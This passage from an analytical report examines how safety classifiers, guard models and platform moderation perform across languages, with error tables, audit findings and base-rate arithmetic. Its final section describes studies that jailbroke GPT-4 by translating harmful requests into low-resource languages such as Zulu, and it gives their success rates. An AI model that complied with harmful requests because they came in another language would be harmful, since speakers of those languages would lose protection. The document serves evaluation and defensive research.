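| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.9 (without Hindi) | 11.6 | 57.1 | 22.7 |
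| Qwen3Guard 8B | 11.2 | 11.6 | 68.6 | 23.5 |
| PolyGuard | 12.3 | 12.6 | 39.3 | 12.7 |

Every miss-rate gap is larger than chance would explain, though the evidence is weakest for the classifier (p = 0.03). The false-positive gaps for the two larger guard models could be due to chance. Sabadin and colleagues describe Arabic as the language that PolyGuard both silences most and protects least, apart from romanised Hindi. The test supports the claim about protection but gives little support to the claim about silencing, because PolyGuard's false-positive rates vary no more across the eleven languages than would be expected by chance.

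Chance alone can produce large gaps in missed hate because each language has only about 20 templates of implicit hate. By the protocol's standard, the experiment is too small to detect a modest shortfall in protection, but the shortfalls here were large enough to detect.

Two features of the test suggest that it understates the problem. None of the eleven languages is low-resource, and *AfriGuard* (2026) reports that guard models do much worse in African languages than in English. HateCheck has also been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the sentences during training.

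### Rare attacks and false alarms

In the earlier Ukrainian example, where one message in 100 was harmful, most flags were mistakes. The problem grows as attacks become rarer. Suppose one message in 1,000 is an attack and a filter catches 90% of attacks. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are attacks, and the filter catches 90 of them. The number of false alarms depends on the other 99,900:

| False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
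|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) gives the same calculation for deepfake detection at the two lower rates. If a filter has a false-positive rate of 1% in English and 5% in Amharic, reviewers will find about 11 false alarms for each real attack in English and 55 in Amharic. If the filter blocks messages automatically, Amharic speakers lose five times as large a share of their harmless messages as English speakers do.

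A detector can score highly on a balanced test and still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a system's instructions. Two of the detectors had F1 scores above 0.98 on English test data, but with 999 harmless messages for every attack, only 7.0% and 3.8% of their alarms would be real.

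The result also depends on which harmless messages the test includes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector with an AUC of 0.879, in a setting where 2% of the recorded agent runs were attacks. About 11.7% of its alarms would be real if all the harmless runs were ordinary, but only 3.9% if they were all deliberately difficult. For the same reason, developers need a separate sample of ordinary messages in each language to predict how many alarms a live service will produce, and shouldn't use false-positive rates from HateCheck for this.

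The share of alarms that are real is also a poor way to compare languages, since attacks may be more common in some than in others. Suppose a filter had the same error rates in English and Amharic, catching 90% of attacks with a 1% false positive rate. If attacks were a tenth as common in Amharic as in English, 8.3% of the English alarms would be real, but only 0.9% of the Amharic ones. A platform that tracked only how often reviewers upheld its flags would wrongly conclude that the filter was less accurate in Amharic.

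Samples of harmless messages have to be large because false-positive rates are low. If a filter flags two of 200 harmless messages, the Wilson interval for its false-positive rate runs from 0.3% to 3.6%. If one message in 1,000 is an attack and the filter catches 90% of attacks, between 2.5% and 25% of its alarms could be real attacks. If it instead flags 100 of 10,000 harmless messages, the range for the share of alarms that are real attacks narrows to between 7% and 10%.

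## Choosing a guard model for multilingual users

Most developers use a published guard model instead of training their own. The model's description usually states how many languages it supports, such as 17 for PolyGuard or 119 for Qwen3Guard, but suppliers determine these numbers differently.

### What a claim of coverage means

Labelled safety data is scarce in most languages, so developers often translate English examples by machine and give each translation the original's label. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard trained on 1.91 million examples, of which 1.47 million were made this way from a single English dataset. The rest are real conversations with chatbots, which GPT-4o labelled.

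People proficient in each language checked 50 examples per language. They rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average, and their majority label for a translation almost always matched the one for its English source, but the same people judged both versions, which may have encouraged matching labels. They agreed only moderately with one another about which examples were harmful (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The translated examples also can't include slurs, scams or threats that exist only in the target language.

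PolyGuard's F1 is 87.1 on its own 17-language test, which Kumar and colleagues made by translating another part of the same English dataset. On XSafety, a multilingual test from other researchers, its F1 is 72.1 in English and 35.3 in the other languages.

Qwen3Guard's developers say it supports 119 languages, but it was trained on few examples in most of them. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Chinese and English make up almost half of its 1.19 million training examples, and 13 languages make up 94%. That leaves about 67,000 examples for the other 106 languages, or about 630 each if spread evenly. They probably weren't, because the developers translated their data into only 15 additional languages. For most of the 119, the claim of support seems to be based on the underlying Qwen3 model, which supports the same number of languages, and not on safety examples.

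Qwen3Guard labels each message safe, controversial or unsafe, and each service decides whether to block controversial messages. On ToxicChat, an English test, the largest model's F1 is 68.9 if controversial counts as unsafe and 82.8 if it counts as safe. On Aegis, another English test, the stricter setting scores 91.4 and the looser one 76.0. The published average of 90.0 over seven English tests uses the better setting for each test. A live service has to choose one setting, and either gives an average of about 86.

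A list of supported languages may not predict what a guard flags. *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of safety filters for Polish, lists eight supported languages for Meta's Llama Guard: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) gave the guard the same requests in eight languages, asking for articles based on false claims. Llama Guard 3 flagged 42.6% of the requests in English and 37.8% in French. In two languages not on the list, it flagged 50.3% (Urdu) and only 9.1% (Igbo).

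The test had no harmless requests, so the high figure for Urdu could mean that the guard detects harm better in Urdu or that it flags more of everything. Many of the requests, such as a false claim about the number of full-time jobs, fit none of the guard's categories of harm. This helps explain why the guard let through more than half of all the requests even in English.

### HaloGuard's errors by language

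*HaloGuard 1.0*, a July 2026 technical report from Astroware AI, gives both error rates by language group for two guards, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. The company generated English prompts in pairs, one harmful and one harmless on the same topic, and translated both into 46 languages. An earlier design translated only the harmful prompts, and the resulting model treated non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

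The company also disguised harmful and harmless prompts in the same ways, so that a disguise alone would not indicate harm. Among the translated prompts, however, it used look-alike letters only in Latin-script languages, not in Russian or Greek.

The following rates are percentages:

| Language group | False positives, 0.8B | Misses, 0.8B | False positives, 4B | Misses, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
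| English | 22.1 | 0.3 | 16.1 | 0.3 |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2 | 1.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5 | 1.4 | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| Arabic-script | 22.9 | 2.0 | 17.8 | 2.6 |
| Indic | 68.5 | 5.8 | 60.7 | 9.3 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7 | 8.7 | 52.6 | 12.0 |

Miss rates are low in most groups. The false-positive rates for Arabic-script languages and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean are close to the English rate, so non-Latin script alone no longer seems to cause many false alarms. But in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, both models flag more than half of the harmless prompts. The text of *HaloGuard 1.0* compares the smaller model's rates with an English false-positive rate of 4.3%, but that figure comes from different tests, so the English row in the table is the fairer baseline.

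The two worst rows probably describe one language each. The company reports an overall false-positive rate of 23.9% for the smaller model. PolyGuard's test contains English, ten other European languages, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Hindi and Thai. Counting each of these 17 languages once gives the same figure:

(22.1 + 10 × 16.2 + 3 × 22.5 + 22.9 + 68.5 + 62.7) / 17 = 23.9

The larger model's overall rate of 19.2% matches in the same way. If the rates come from this test, "Indic" means Hindi and "Southeast Asian" means Thai. The rates would therefore provide little evidence about Bengali, Tamil, Vietnamese or Indonesian, which the company also lists as covered.

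An average over languages would hide the larger model's weak results in two groups. Its average F1 is 88.0, slightly above PolyGuard's 87.1 on the same test, but it scores only 67.0 and 68.4 in those groups. Choosing the larger model over the smaller one doesn't solve the problem, because although it flags fewer harmless prompts in every group, it misses more harmful ones in every group except English.

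The cause of the false alarms is unclear. The company attributes them partly to a shortage of harmful training examples in the two weak groups, but by its own figures, harmful prompts make up a larger share of the training data in those groups (28.7% for Indic languages and 30.1% for Southeast Asian languages) than in Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%).

HaloGuard's training data includes seven African languages, but the results give no separate scores for them. HaloGuard's developer normally used a second model to check that translated harmful prompts kept their intent. In an Amharic trial, that model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including manual review, found accurate. The developer then switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

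For Hindi, it instructed the translating model to use Devanagari and never Latin letters. Most of the Hindi messages in the maternal health study described earlier were in Latin letters, so a similar service would need its own test.

### When only the user's request changes language

Some guards check the actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as email or online banking. Before each step, the guard receives the user's request, a record of the agent's work so far and the proposed action, then allows or blocks that action.

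Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested whether a guard model's decisions depend on the language of the request. Their test, LinguaGuardBench, uses 1,220 labelled steps from an existing English benchmark, 868 harmless and 352 unsafe. They translated the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left the agent's record, the proposed action and the correct decision unchanged.

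Some guards change their decisions for trivial reasons, so the researchers also measured this noise. They made a placebo version of each English request by changing only its spaces, and counted how many decisions changed:

adjusted change = share of decisions changed by translation − share changed by the placebo

For TS-Guard, a guard built for agents, translation into Turkish changed 9.3% of decisions and the placebo changed 4.5%, so the adjusted change is 4.8 percentage points. Without the placebo, almost half of the changes would have been wrongly attributed to Turkish.

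A further control was to reword the requests in English in six ways. For general-purpose models, the share of decisions that changed was at most 1.4 percentage points higher than with the placebo. Translation had a larger effect, especially in low-resource languages. Across nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average adjusted change was 1.5 points in French and 4.4 in Amharic.

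The next table shows seven of the 19 guards in the study. Each cell gives harmless steps blocked, then attacks missed. The English column gives percentages, and the other columns give the change in percentage points after translation.

| Guard | English | German | French | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8 / 2.3 | +4.7 / 0.0 | +0.1 / +0.6 | +4.1 / −0.3 | −0.8 / −0.3 | +5.0 / −1.7 |
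| Gemma 4 12B | 30.3 / 0.0 | +0.3 / 0.0 | +0.2 / 0.0 | +2.0 / 0.0 | +0.8 / 0.0 | +2.8 / 0.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 17.2 / 46.0 | −0.7 / +3.1 | −1.2 / +4.5 | −0.6 / +4.3 | −1.0 / +3.7 | −1.4 / +7.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 26.2 / 13.6 | +0.6 / −0.6 | +0.2 / −0.6 | −0.2 / +1.1 | +0.6 / +3.1 | +2.5 / −1.4 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 7.1 / 10.8 | +3.6 / +2.6 | +1.0 / +0.9 | +2.8 / +3.1 | −2.2 / +0.6 | +1.8 / −0.3 |
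| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.2 / 1.2 | −0.1 / +0.2 | −0.3 / 0.0 | +0.5 / +0.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2 / 2.3 | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |

Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless steps after translation, by up to 5.0 points. Recall (the share of attacks caught) fell by a statistically significant amount only in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters, by up to 7.4 points.

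A guard model's size only roughly predicts which error will grow after translation. Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, barely changed. ShieldAgent, a 7-billion-parameter guard built for agents, changed more decisions than any other guard, but the share of harmless steps it blocked fell by 3.8 to 7.6 percentage points, with no significant loss of recall.

Performance varies much more between guards than between languages. Nemotron Nano 9B missed 46% of attacks in English and about 53% in Amharic, so it was a poor choice in either language. Most services can sensibly start by picking a guard that works well in English, as long as they then test it in their users' languages.

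Averages also hide severe failures on particular requests. Translating a request about Paris hotels into Turkish raised the share of its steps that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%. Translating a request to show unread emails into Amharic raised the share blocked by Nemotron 3.5 from 36% to 93%. The 1,220 steps come from only 58 requests, so the margins of error are probably too narrow, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge.

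Gemini's perfect stability does not show how well it understands Amharic. When the researchers removed the user's request, Gemini gave the same decision in all 3,660 comparisons, so the English record of the agent's work was enough for it to decide. An agent for Amharic speakers would often handle emails and web pages in Amharic too, which the study did not test. Claude Sonnet 5 was also stable, but the researchers tested it only in German, French and Turkish.

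The study can't separate the effect of script from that of scarce data. Amharic had the largest increases in both kinds of error, but it is both low-resource and the only one of the five languages in a non-Latin script. Swahili is in the same resource class but uses Latin letters, and its error rates rose in some cases and fell in others. That might suggest an effect of script, but the two languages also differ in many other ways.

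Translation quality may also differ. None of the researchers reads Swahili or Amharic, so they relied on two models to check the translations. The main checking model accepted 57 of 58 Swahili requests but only 51 of 58 Amharic ones, and the researchers repaired four of the Amharic translations. Separating the two effects would require several languages of each kind, including high-resource languages in other scripts, such as Russian and Japanese.

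### Guards for African languages

*AfriGuard* (October 2026) tested guard models on about 1,000 prompts in each of ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Zulu. A language model wrote English prompts about local situations, such as fake charity appeals for refugees in Goma. Native speakers labelled the prompts and corrected machine translations of them.

Google's ShieldGemma 9B had an average F1 of 53.1% at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, and nearly half of the dedicated guards scored no higher. Random guessing would score about 50%, because the test has about as many safe prompts as unsafe ones. Llama Guard and WildGuard erred mainly by missing harmful prompts, while the other guards, including PolyGuard, tended to flag harmless ones.

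The researchers then trained their own guard from a language model adapted to African languages. It has 270 million parameters, about a thirtieth as many as ShieldGemma 9B, and they describe its performance as competitive. Matching ShieldGemma here would be a modest achievement. The comparison also favours the new guard because its training and test prompts came from the same process, though with different scenarios. Still, the result shows that a guard for these languages can be small enough to run with little compute.

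General-purpose models did better than dedicated guards. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, an open model adapted to African languages, reached an average F1 of 90.6%. But a general-purpose model may decline to judge sensitive text. When asked to assess other models' answers, Claude Fable 5 gave no verdict on 10.8% of the harmless cases in African languages, compared with 3.4% in English. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged every harmless case but gave no verdict on 36.3% of unsafe cases in African languages, compared with 5.2% in English. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always gave a verdict.

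*AfriGuard* also found that models sometimes appear to refuse harmful requests in African languages when in fact they can't write a useful answer. Their replies may be incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 74.1 out of 100 for language quality in English and 8.4 in the African languages.

A test that counts every unhelpful reply as a refusal would make such a model look safe, but that apparent safety could disappear once a newer version writes the language better. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol label failed answers separately from real refusals. Human reviewers in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba agreed with at least 87% of its labels.

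They also trained a small model to detect refusals. Its F1 was above 90, while an existing detector not trained on African languages scored below 70. However, every unsafe prompt in their data was paired with a refusal and every safe prompt with an answer. Because the detector receives both the prompt and the reply, it may partly have learned to recognise unsafe prompts.

### What to ask before adopting a guard

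A developer can put these questions to the supplier:

1. How many training examples are there in each language, and how many of them did native speakers write or check?
2. Do the examples include romanised and mixed-language text, both harmful and harmless?
3. What are the false-positive and miss rates in each language, at the setting the service will use?
4. Did the tests cover the same task? HaloGuard judges only users' prompts, for instance, so it can't catch a harmful reply or an agent's unsafe action.
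5. Do the guard's categories include the harms that matter to the service, such as misinformation or local scams?
6. How often does the guard fail to give a verdict in each language? The developer then has to decide whether to block those messages, let them through or send them to a person.

If the supplier has no error rates for a language, the developer will have to measure them, using the sample sizes given earlier. For an agent guard, Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest translating long, multi-task requests into a low-resource language as a low-effort first test, to see whether the guard's decisions change.

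## Auditing moderation on social platforms

The tests described so far mostly used models that anyone can download, but outsiders can't freely test the filters inside Facebook or TikTok. Audits of these platforms therefore rely on interviews, surveys and whatever data a company agrees to share. These audits rarely produce error rates, but they help explain how errors arise. Three causes recur: a platform has no classifier for a language, its classifier scores text in the language or dialect inaccurately, or its human reviewers don't know the dialect.

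### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

During the violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, civil society groups complained that Meta was restricting Palestinian speech on its platforms and leaving up antisemitic posts and incitement. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, recommended an independent study of whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta commissioned the study from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published it in September 2022 as *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*.

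BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by its decisions, examined individual removals and account restrictions, and analysed internal data on moderation cases. It found that Meta wrongly removed content and missed harmful content in both Arabic and Hebrew. Arabic speakers had more wrongful removals per user, while Meta missed more harmful content in Hebrew. The finding about missed content in Hebrew rests on interviews and internal documents, because Meta had no specific measure of missed harm. BSR found no intentional bias, but it found that some policies and practices affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently.

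BSR published no rates because Meta's data was not reliable enough for detailed disclosure, and no one knew how many posts in each country broke the rules. These gaps matter because the number of errors per user can differ between groups even if the filter has the same false-positive rate for both. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts, a group of 1,000 users who each write ten harmless posts will have 100 posts wrongly flagged, while a group of 1,000 who each write 20 will have 200. BSR's finding means that Arabic speakers experienced more errors per person, but it doesn't establish a higher false-positive rate in Arabic.

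### Surveys and interviews in four languages

Between 2024 and 2025, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit, studied moderation in four low-resource languages or groups of dialects. Tamil and Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia) have non-Latin scripts, though people often romanise them. Swahili and Quechua (a group of Indigenous languages in the Andes) use Latin letters. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the results. The last column shows how many surveyed users said a platform had ever removed or restricted their content.

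| Language | Countries surveyed | Users surveyed | People interviewed | Reported a removal or restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | India, Sri Lanka | 147 | 17 | 57.8% |
| Quechua | Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia | 161 | 15 | 42.2% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia | 111 | 14 | 41.4% |
| Swahili | Kenya, Tanzania | 143 | 23 | 22.4% |

These percentages include justified removals, so they are not false-positive rates, and they aren't adjusted for how much each person posts. Many respondents also post in more than one language, so a Quechua speaker may have lost a post in Spanish. The surveys had no comparison group of English speakers, and they covered frequent social media users, not the general population.

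A low figure can also mean that a platform checks very little, as with the keyword list that flagged almost no Arabic. Swahili speakers reported the fewest removals, but about three-quarters of them worried about hate speech. More than 70% of respondents in each of the other languages shared this worry, so it doesn't prove that platforms missed more harm in Swahili.

The interviews are more useful for finding causes, because they included moderators and company employees. Their accounts describe how the systems work but can't establish how often a problem occurs.

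### No classifier for the language

In May 2021 Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. BSR gives this as one reason Meta's software detected potential violations at a much higher rate in Arabic. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking employees and outsourced moderators in the weeks before the crisis. Hebrew is in class 3 of the resource scheme described earlier, so even a language with a strong web presence can lack a classifier.

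The gap seems to have been wider in Quechua. Users told Elswah and colleagues that platforms often left Quechua posts unmoderated. Some therefore wrote in Quechua when they expected a platform to remove the same statement in Spanish. One major company had only brought in moderators who spoke Indigenous languages a few years earlier.

Some companies use machine translation to fill such gaps. A representative of one company told the researchers that the company sometimes translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. In the Tamil study, moderators who did not know the original language had to judge posts that software had translated into English. Translation does not help if the rules omit a local form of abuse. Former Quechua moderators said that some harmful posts stayed up because they used terms that had no Spanish equivalent and that no written rule covered.

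Harmful content that moderation misses can have consequences beyond the platform. Sabadin and colleagues cite an earlier BSR assessment from 2018, which concluded that Facebook had not done enough to stop people from using it to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite a 2023 Amnesty International report on the conflict in northern Ethiopia. Amnesty found that Meta's moderation systems had failed to respond appropriately to content targeting Tigrayans, while its algorithms amplified that content. Both conclusions concern the company's wider response, so they can't show how much of the failure a better classifier would have prevented.

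### Classifiers and word lists that misjudge a dialect

BSR thought Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. Palestinian Arabic is less common, and the classifiers learned from the decisions of reviewers who may not have understood it. BSR gave no scores by dialect, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta could have fixed the problem with a different cut-off or needed a better classifier.

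In *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, Elswah (2024) cites a researcher at a social media company who said that many models trained on Moroccan or Algerian Arabic perform worse than those trained on Modern Standard Arabic, because there is less data. The available datasets also contain too little romanised Arabic and code-switching.

Part of the weakness comes from the underlying language models. *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) summarises a 2023 CDT report by Nicholas and Bhatia, which states that training text in low-resource languages is often mistranslated or comes from a few sources, such as religious texts and Wikipedia. Multilingual models compensate by applying patterns learned from other languages, mainly English, which can introduce unsuitable assumptions.

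Content creators in the Maghreb noticed that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allahu Akbar" ("God is the greatest"), a phrase used in prayer and to express joy. A researcher at a social media company suggested that nobody familiar with the phrase had helped train the model. This was a guess about what users had observed, and a simple word list could have the same effect.

In another case, a word list was certainly the cause. In May 2021 an outsourced worker for Meta copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. The worker added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags, which hid it from search results. People were using the hashtag to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Meta began to investigate on 11 May and published an explanation the next day.

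Native speakers labelled the examples in *AfriHate*, a 2025 collection of hate speech and abuse in fifteen African languages. According to Sabadin and colleagues, *AfriHate* notes documented cases in the Global South where moderation was absent, and others where keywords taken out of context led to censorship. In its own tests, how well models performed depended heavily on the language.

### Reviewers who do not know the dialect

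The word "shoga" can mean "friend" in Tanzanian Swahili, but in Kenya it is more likely to mean "gay". In her Swahili study, Elswah found that the outsourcing companies in Nairobi hired almost only Kenyans, who also had to judge Tanzanian posts. A former moderator said that when they didn't understand a post, they guessed or asked a quality analyst, who was also Kenyan.

An internal accuracy check might miss a moderation error. If a reviewer and an analyst both misread a Tanzanian post in the same way, the platform will record the decision as correct, and the wrong label may then enter a classifier's training data.

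Moderators in the Maghreb described similar difficulties with posts from across the Arab world. They had to pass a test on Arabic dialects, but told Elswah and colleagues that such tests were easy. Their workload left little time to investigate an unfamiliar word. One TikTok moderator reviewed about 170 videos a day and had between 20 seconds and a minute for each decision.

Matching reviewers to posts by country is possible on a small scale. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform with about three million daily users, has moderators from each country review posts from that country. Digital rights advocates praised the results, but Elswah gives no error rates. The platform uses automation only to remove spam and insults, and to hide posts, pending a moderator's review, once several users have reported them. An organised group could therefore hide harmless posts temporarily by reporting them together.

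### Telling the causes apart

Some wrongful removals result from the platform's own rules. Meta's policy on dangerous organisations restricted praise of groups on US terrorism lists, with no exception for praise of their role in government. Because Hamas governed Gaza, Palestinians could break this rule in ordinary political discussion.

*Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (Bhatia and Elswah, 2025) describes a similar problem with posts about the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, a defunct armed group from Sri Lanka's civil war. One academic said Instagram removed newspaper clippings from the 1980s. A better Tamil classifier might prevent mistaken removals, but if Instagram's rules prohibit such clippings, the classifier would only find them more reliably.

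An auditor with access to a platform could separate the causes by asking speakers of the dialect to judge a sample of posts under the platform's rules. The sample would have to include posts that the platform left up. Comparing these judgements with the platform's scores and decisions would point to different causes:

| Cause | Likely pattern |
|---|---|
| No classifier | Posts have no automatic score, and harmful ones stay up until users report them |
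| A badly chosen cut-off | Harmful posts score higher than harmless ones, but the cut-off is in the wrong place |
| A classifier that can't read the dialect | Harmful and harmless posts get similar scores |
| Reviewers who don't know the dialect | Their decisions often differ from those of the dialect speakers |
| The rule itself | Dialect speakers agree that a post breaks the rule but consider it harmless |

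Appeals are a poor substitute for such a sample because many people never appeal. BSR found that wrongful penalties remained on these people's accounts. Some penalties made a user's posts less visible without notice.

Users can't reliably detect reduced visibility on their own. A Moroccan influencer said her Instagram stories usually reached 20,000 people but barely 1,000 when she mentioned Palestine. The drop may reflect suppression, but audiences can also lose interest in a topic. BSR identified several other possible explanations for reduced reach in May 2021, including a worldwide Instagram fault and a temporary measure that reduced the reach of all repeatedly shared posts.

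### When users disguise harmless posts

Many users in the CDT studies disguised their posts because they expected platforms to remove them unfairly. In the Maghreb, some wrote Arabic without the dots that distinguish many of its letters. An Arabic speaker can still read a greeting such as "blessed Friday" in this form, but a word list may not match it. Some Tamil users put asterisks or spaces inside words.

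Platforms regularly retrain their classifiers on new data, which can include such spellings. A researcher who had worked at a technology company told Elswah that users must keep inventing new spellings before models learn to detect the old ones.

The effect on other people depends on how dotless posts in the training data are labelled. A classifier may start to flag dotless greetings if most of these posts are labelled harmful, or miss abuse written the same way if most are labelled harmless. None of the audits measured either effect.

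People who write abuse also use these spellings. A Tamil language advocate described people replacing the everyday word for "dog" with the classical one, or rearranging its letters, so that readers would understand it but the algorithm would not detect it.

Some text treated as disguised is ordinary writing. Elswah and colleagues list romanised and mixed-language Tamil among users' tactics for evading moderation, but they also report that people write this way for "ease and convenience". Romanised Arabic normally uses digits for some letters, so a digit inside a word is not necessarily a disguise. A developer who collected all such messages as examples of obfuscation would train a filter to treat ordinary writing as suspicious.

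### What the companies said and changed

US companies told CDT that they apply the same rules worldwide because this treats users equally and makes it harder for governments to interfere. Platforms also said automated tools for low-resource languages are difficult and expensive to build because training data is scarce. Researchers who work on these languages replied that they had already built datasets and tools, which companies rarely used.

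Meta responded to BSR's 21 recommendations in September 2022. It agreed to implement ten, partly implement four and assess the feasibility of six, and declined to act further on one. In its final update, Meta (2025) says that it has fully implemented 16, is still working on one and will take no further action on four.

The total of 16 is generous. It includes four measures that Meta had already completed when it first responded and had previously counted under "no further action". Meta also marks a recommendation as complete once it has met its own commitment, even if it committed to only part of what BSR proposed. For example, BSR called for more staff and resources for the channels through which outside groups report urgent problems. Meta clarified the scope of these channels and improved their tools, and says that responses are now faster.

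In November 2024, Meta launched a system that detects an Arabic post's dialect and prioritises the post for moderators likely to understand it. Elswah's study of the Maghreb predates the launch, so its findings don't show whether the system works.

Meta expects fewer errors but gives no rates from before or after the change. It also doesn't say how well the system identifies romanised Arabic, or short posts that could belong to several dialects. Better routing can improve reviewers' decisions, but a classifier will benefit only if Meta retrains it on the improved labels.

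Meta decided not to pursue two proposals that would have made errors easier to find. One was to give users a more specific explanation of how a post had broken the rules. Meta said it already did this in the vast majority of cases and that the remaining cases were a lower priority than other work. The other was to track how much hate speech targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims. Meta is still developing a way to count the posts it removes under its own rules after government requests.

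### Language models and transparency in 2026

Elswah and colleagues report that companies have begun to use large language models for moderation in low-resource languages, including Quechua. Many of the linguists and developers they interviewed thought the technology was not ready. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content in the same four languages, and also found that moderation systems struggle with them.

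In *Our Content Should Be Treated Differently*, Thakur (2026) returned to the Quechua survey and interviews and added an analysis of comments on videos by six women who make content about Quechua language and culture. The study suggests that platforms' AI tools perform worse in Quechua and fail to protect these women from abuse.

Thakur's own measuring tool has a similar weakness. It is a classifier trained on English and Spanish posts to sort the comments into types of abuse. In validation, its F1 for hate speech was only 0.43, based on 21 examples. It may therefore miss or mislabel abuse in Quechua, so its counts are weak evidence of how much abuse the women receive in that language.

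The Oversight Board has also taken up the use of language models in moderation. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, submitted to the Board in October 2026, argues that these models could review more posts and give users better explanations, but warns that they may miss coded language and wordplay across languages. One example is the juice-box emoji, used to mean "Jews" because the English words sound alike. A filter that blocked the emoji would also block posts about juice. CyberWell campaigns against online antisemitism, so its main concern is hate that platforms fail to remove.

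Outsiders still need error rates for each language to judge whether such models help. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires very large platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language, but this requirement doesn't cover languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua.

Elswah and colleagues propose that platforms tell users whether a person or an automated tool moderated their post, and whether the tool's training included the language of the post. A Tamil speaker could then challenge a removal on the grounds that the tool was not trained on Tamil.

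## Measuring how often models comply with harmful requests in other languages

Outsiders can test chatbots more freely than they can test platform filters. They send a model the same harmful requests in several languages and measure the share it complies with, called the attack success rate. The difference in this rate between languages is the safety gap. Since 2023, researchers have reported results ranging from a gap of almost 80 percentage points to models that comply more often in English, partly because they counted compliance differently.

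### How the first studies counted success

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, machine-translated 520 harmful English requests into twelve languages and sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They translated the replies back into English, and people labelled each one as engaging with the request, refusing it, or unclear (for example, nonsense or just a translation of the request).

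GPT-4 complied with just under 1% of the requests in English. The much-quoted figure of 79% for low-resource languages is the share of requests that GPT-4 complied with in at least one of four languages, and the rate for each language alone is lower. All figures in this table are percentages, and the last column leaves out unclear replies.

| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear | Complied, among clear replies |
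|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 | 76 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 | 49 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 | 86 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 | 47 |
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 1 |

The four rates average 35%. If success in each language were independent of success in the others, trying all four would work for 84% of requests, so the combined figure of 79% is about what four attempts should produce. That figure is a fair estimate of how often a persistent attacker could succeed, but the 53% rate for Zulu is the one to compare with English when judging how well Zulu speakers are protected.

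All four languages use Latin letters. Seven of the other eight use other scripts, and GPT-4 complied with 2.3% (Ukrainian) to 13.3% (Bengali) of requests in them. In this test, whether a language was low-resource mattered far more than its script.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, built MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English requests that native speakers translated into nine languages. They tested ChatGPT and the same version of GPT-4. Google Translate put the replies into English, and GPT-4 labelled them safe, unsafe or invalid. The following are the percentages of unsafe replies, averaged over three languages in each group:

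| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.6 | 4.3 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 10.2 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to encounter harmful content as speakers of high-resource ones. For ChatGPT, most of this difference comes from Bengali, where its rate of harmful responses was 28.3%. The other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, must average about 8%, which is below the medium-resource figure.

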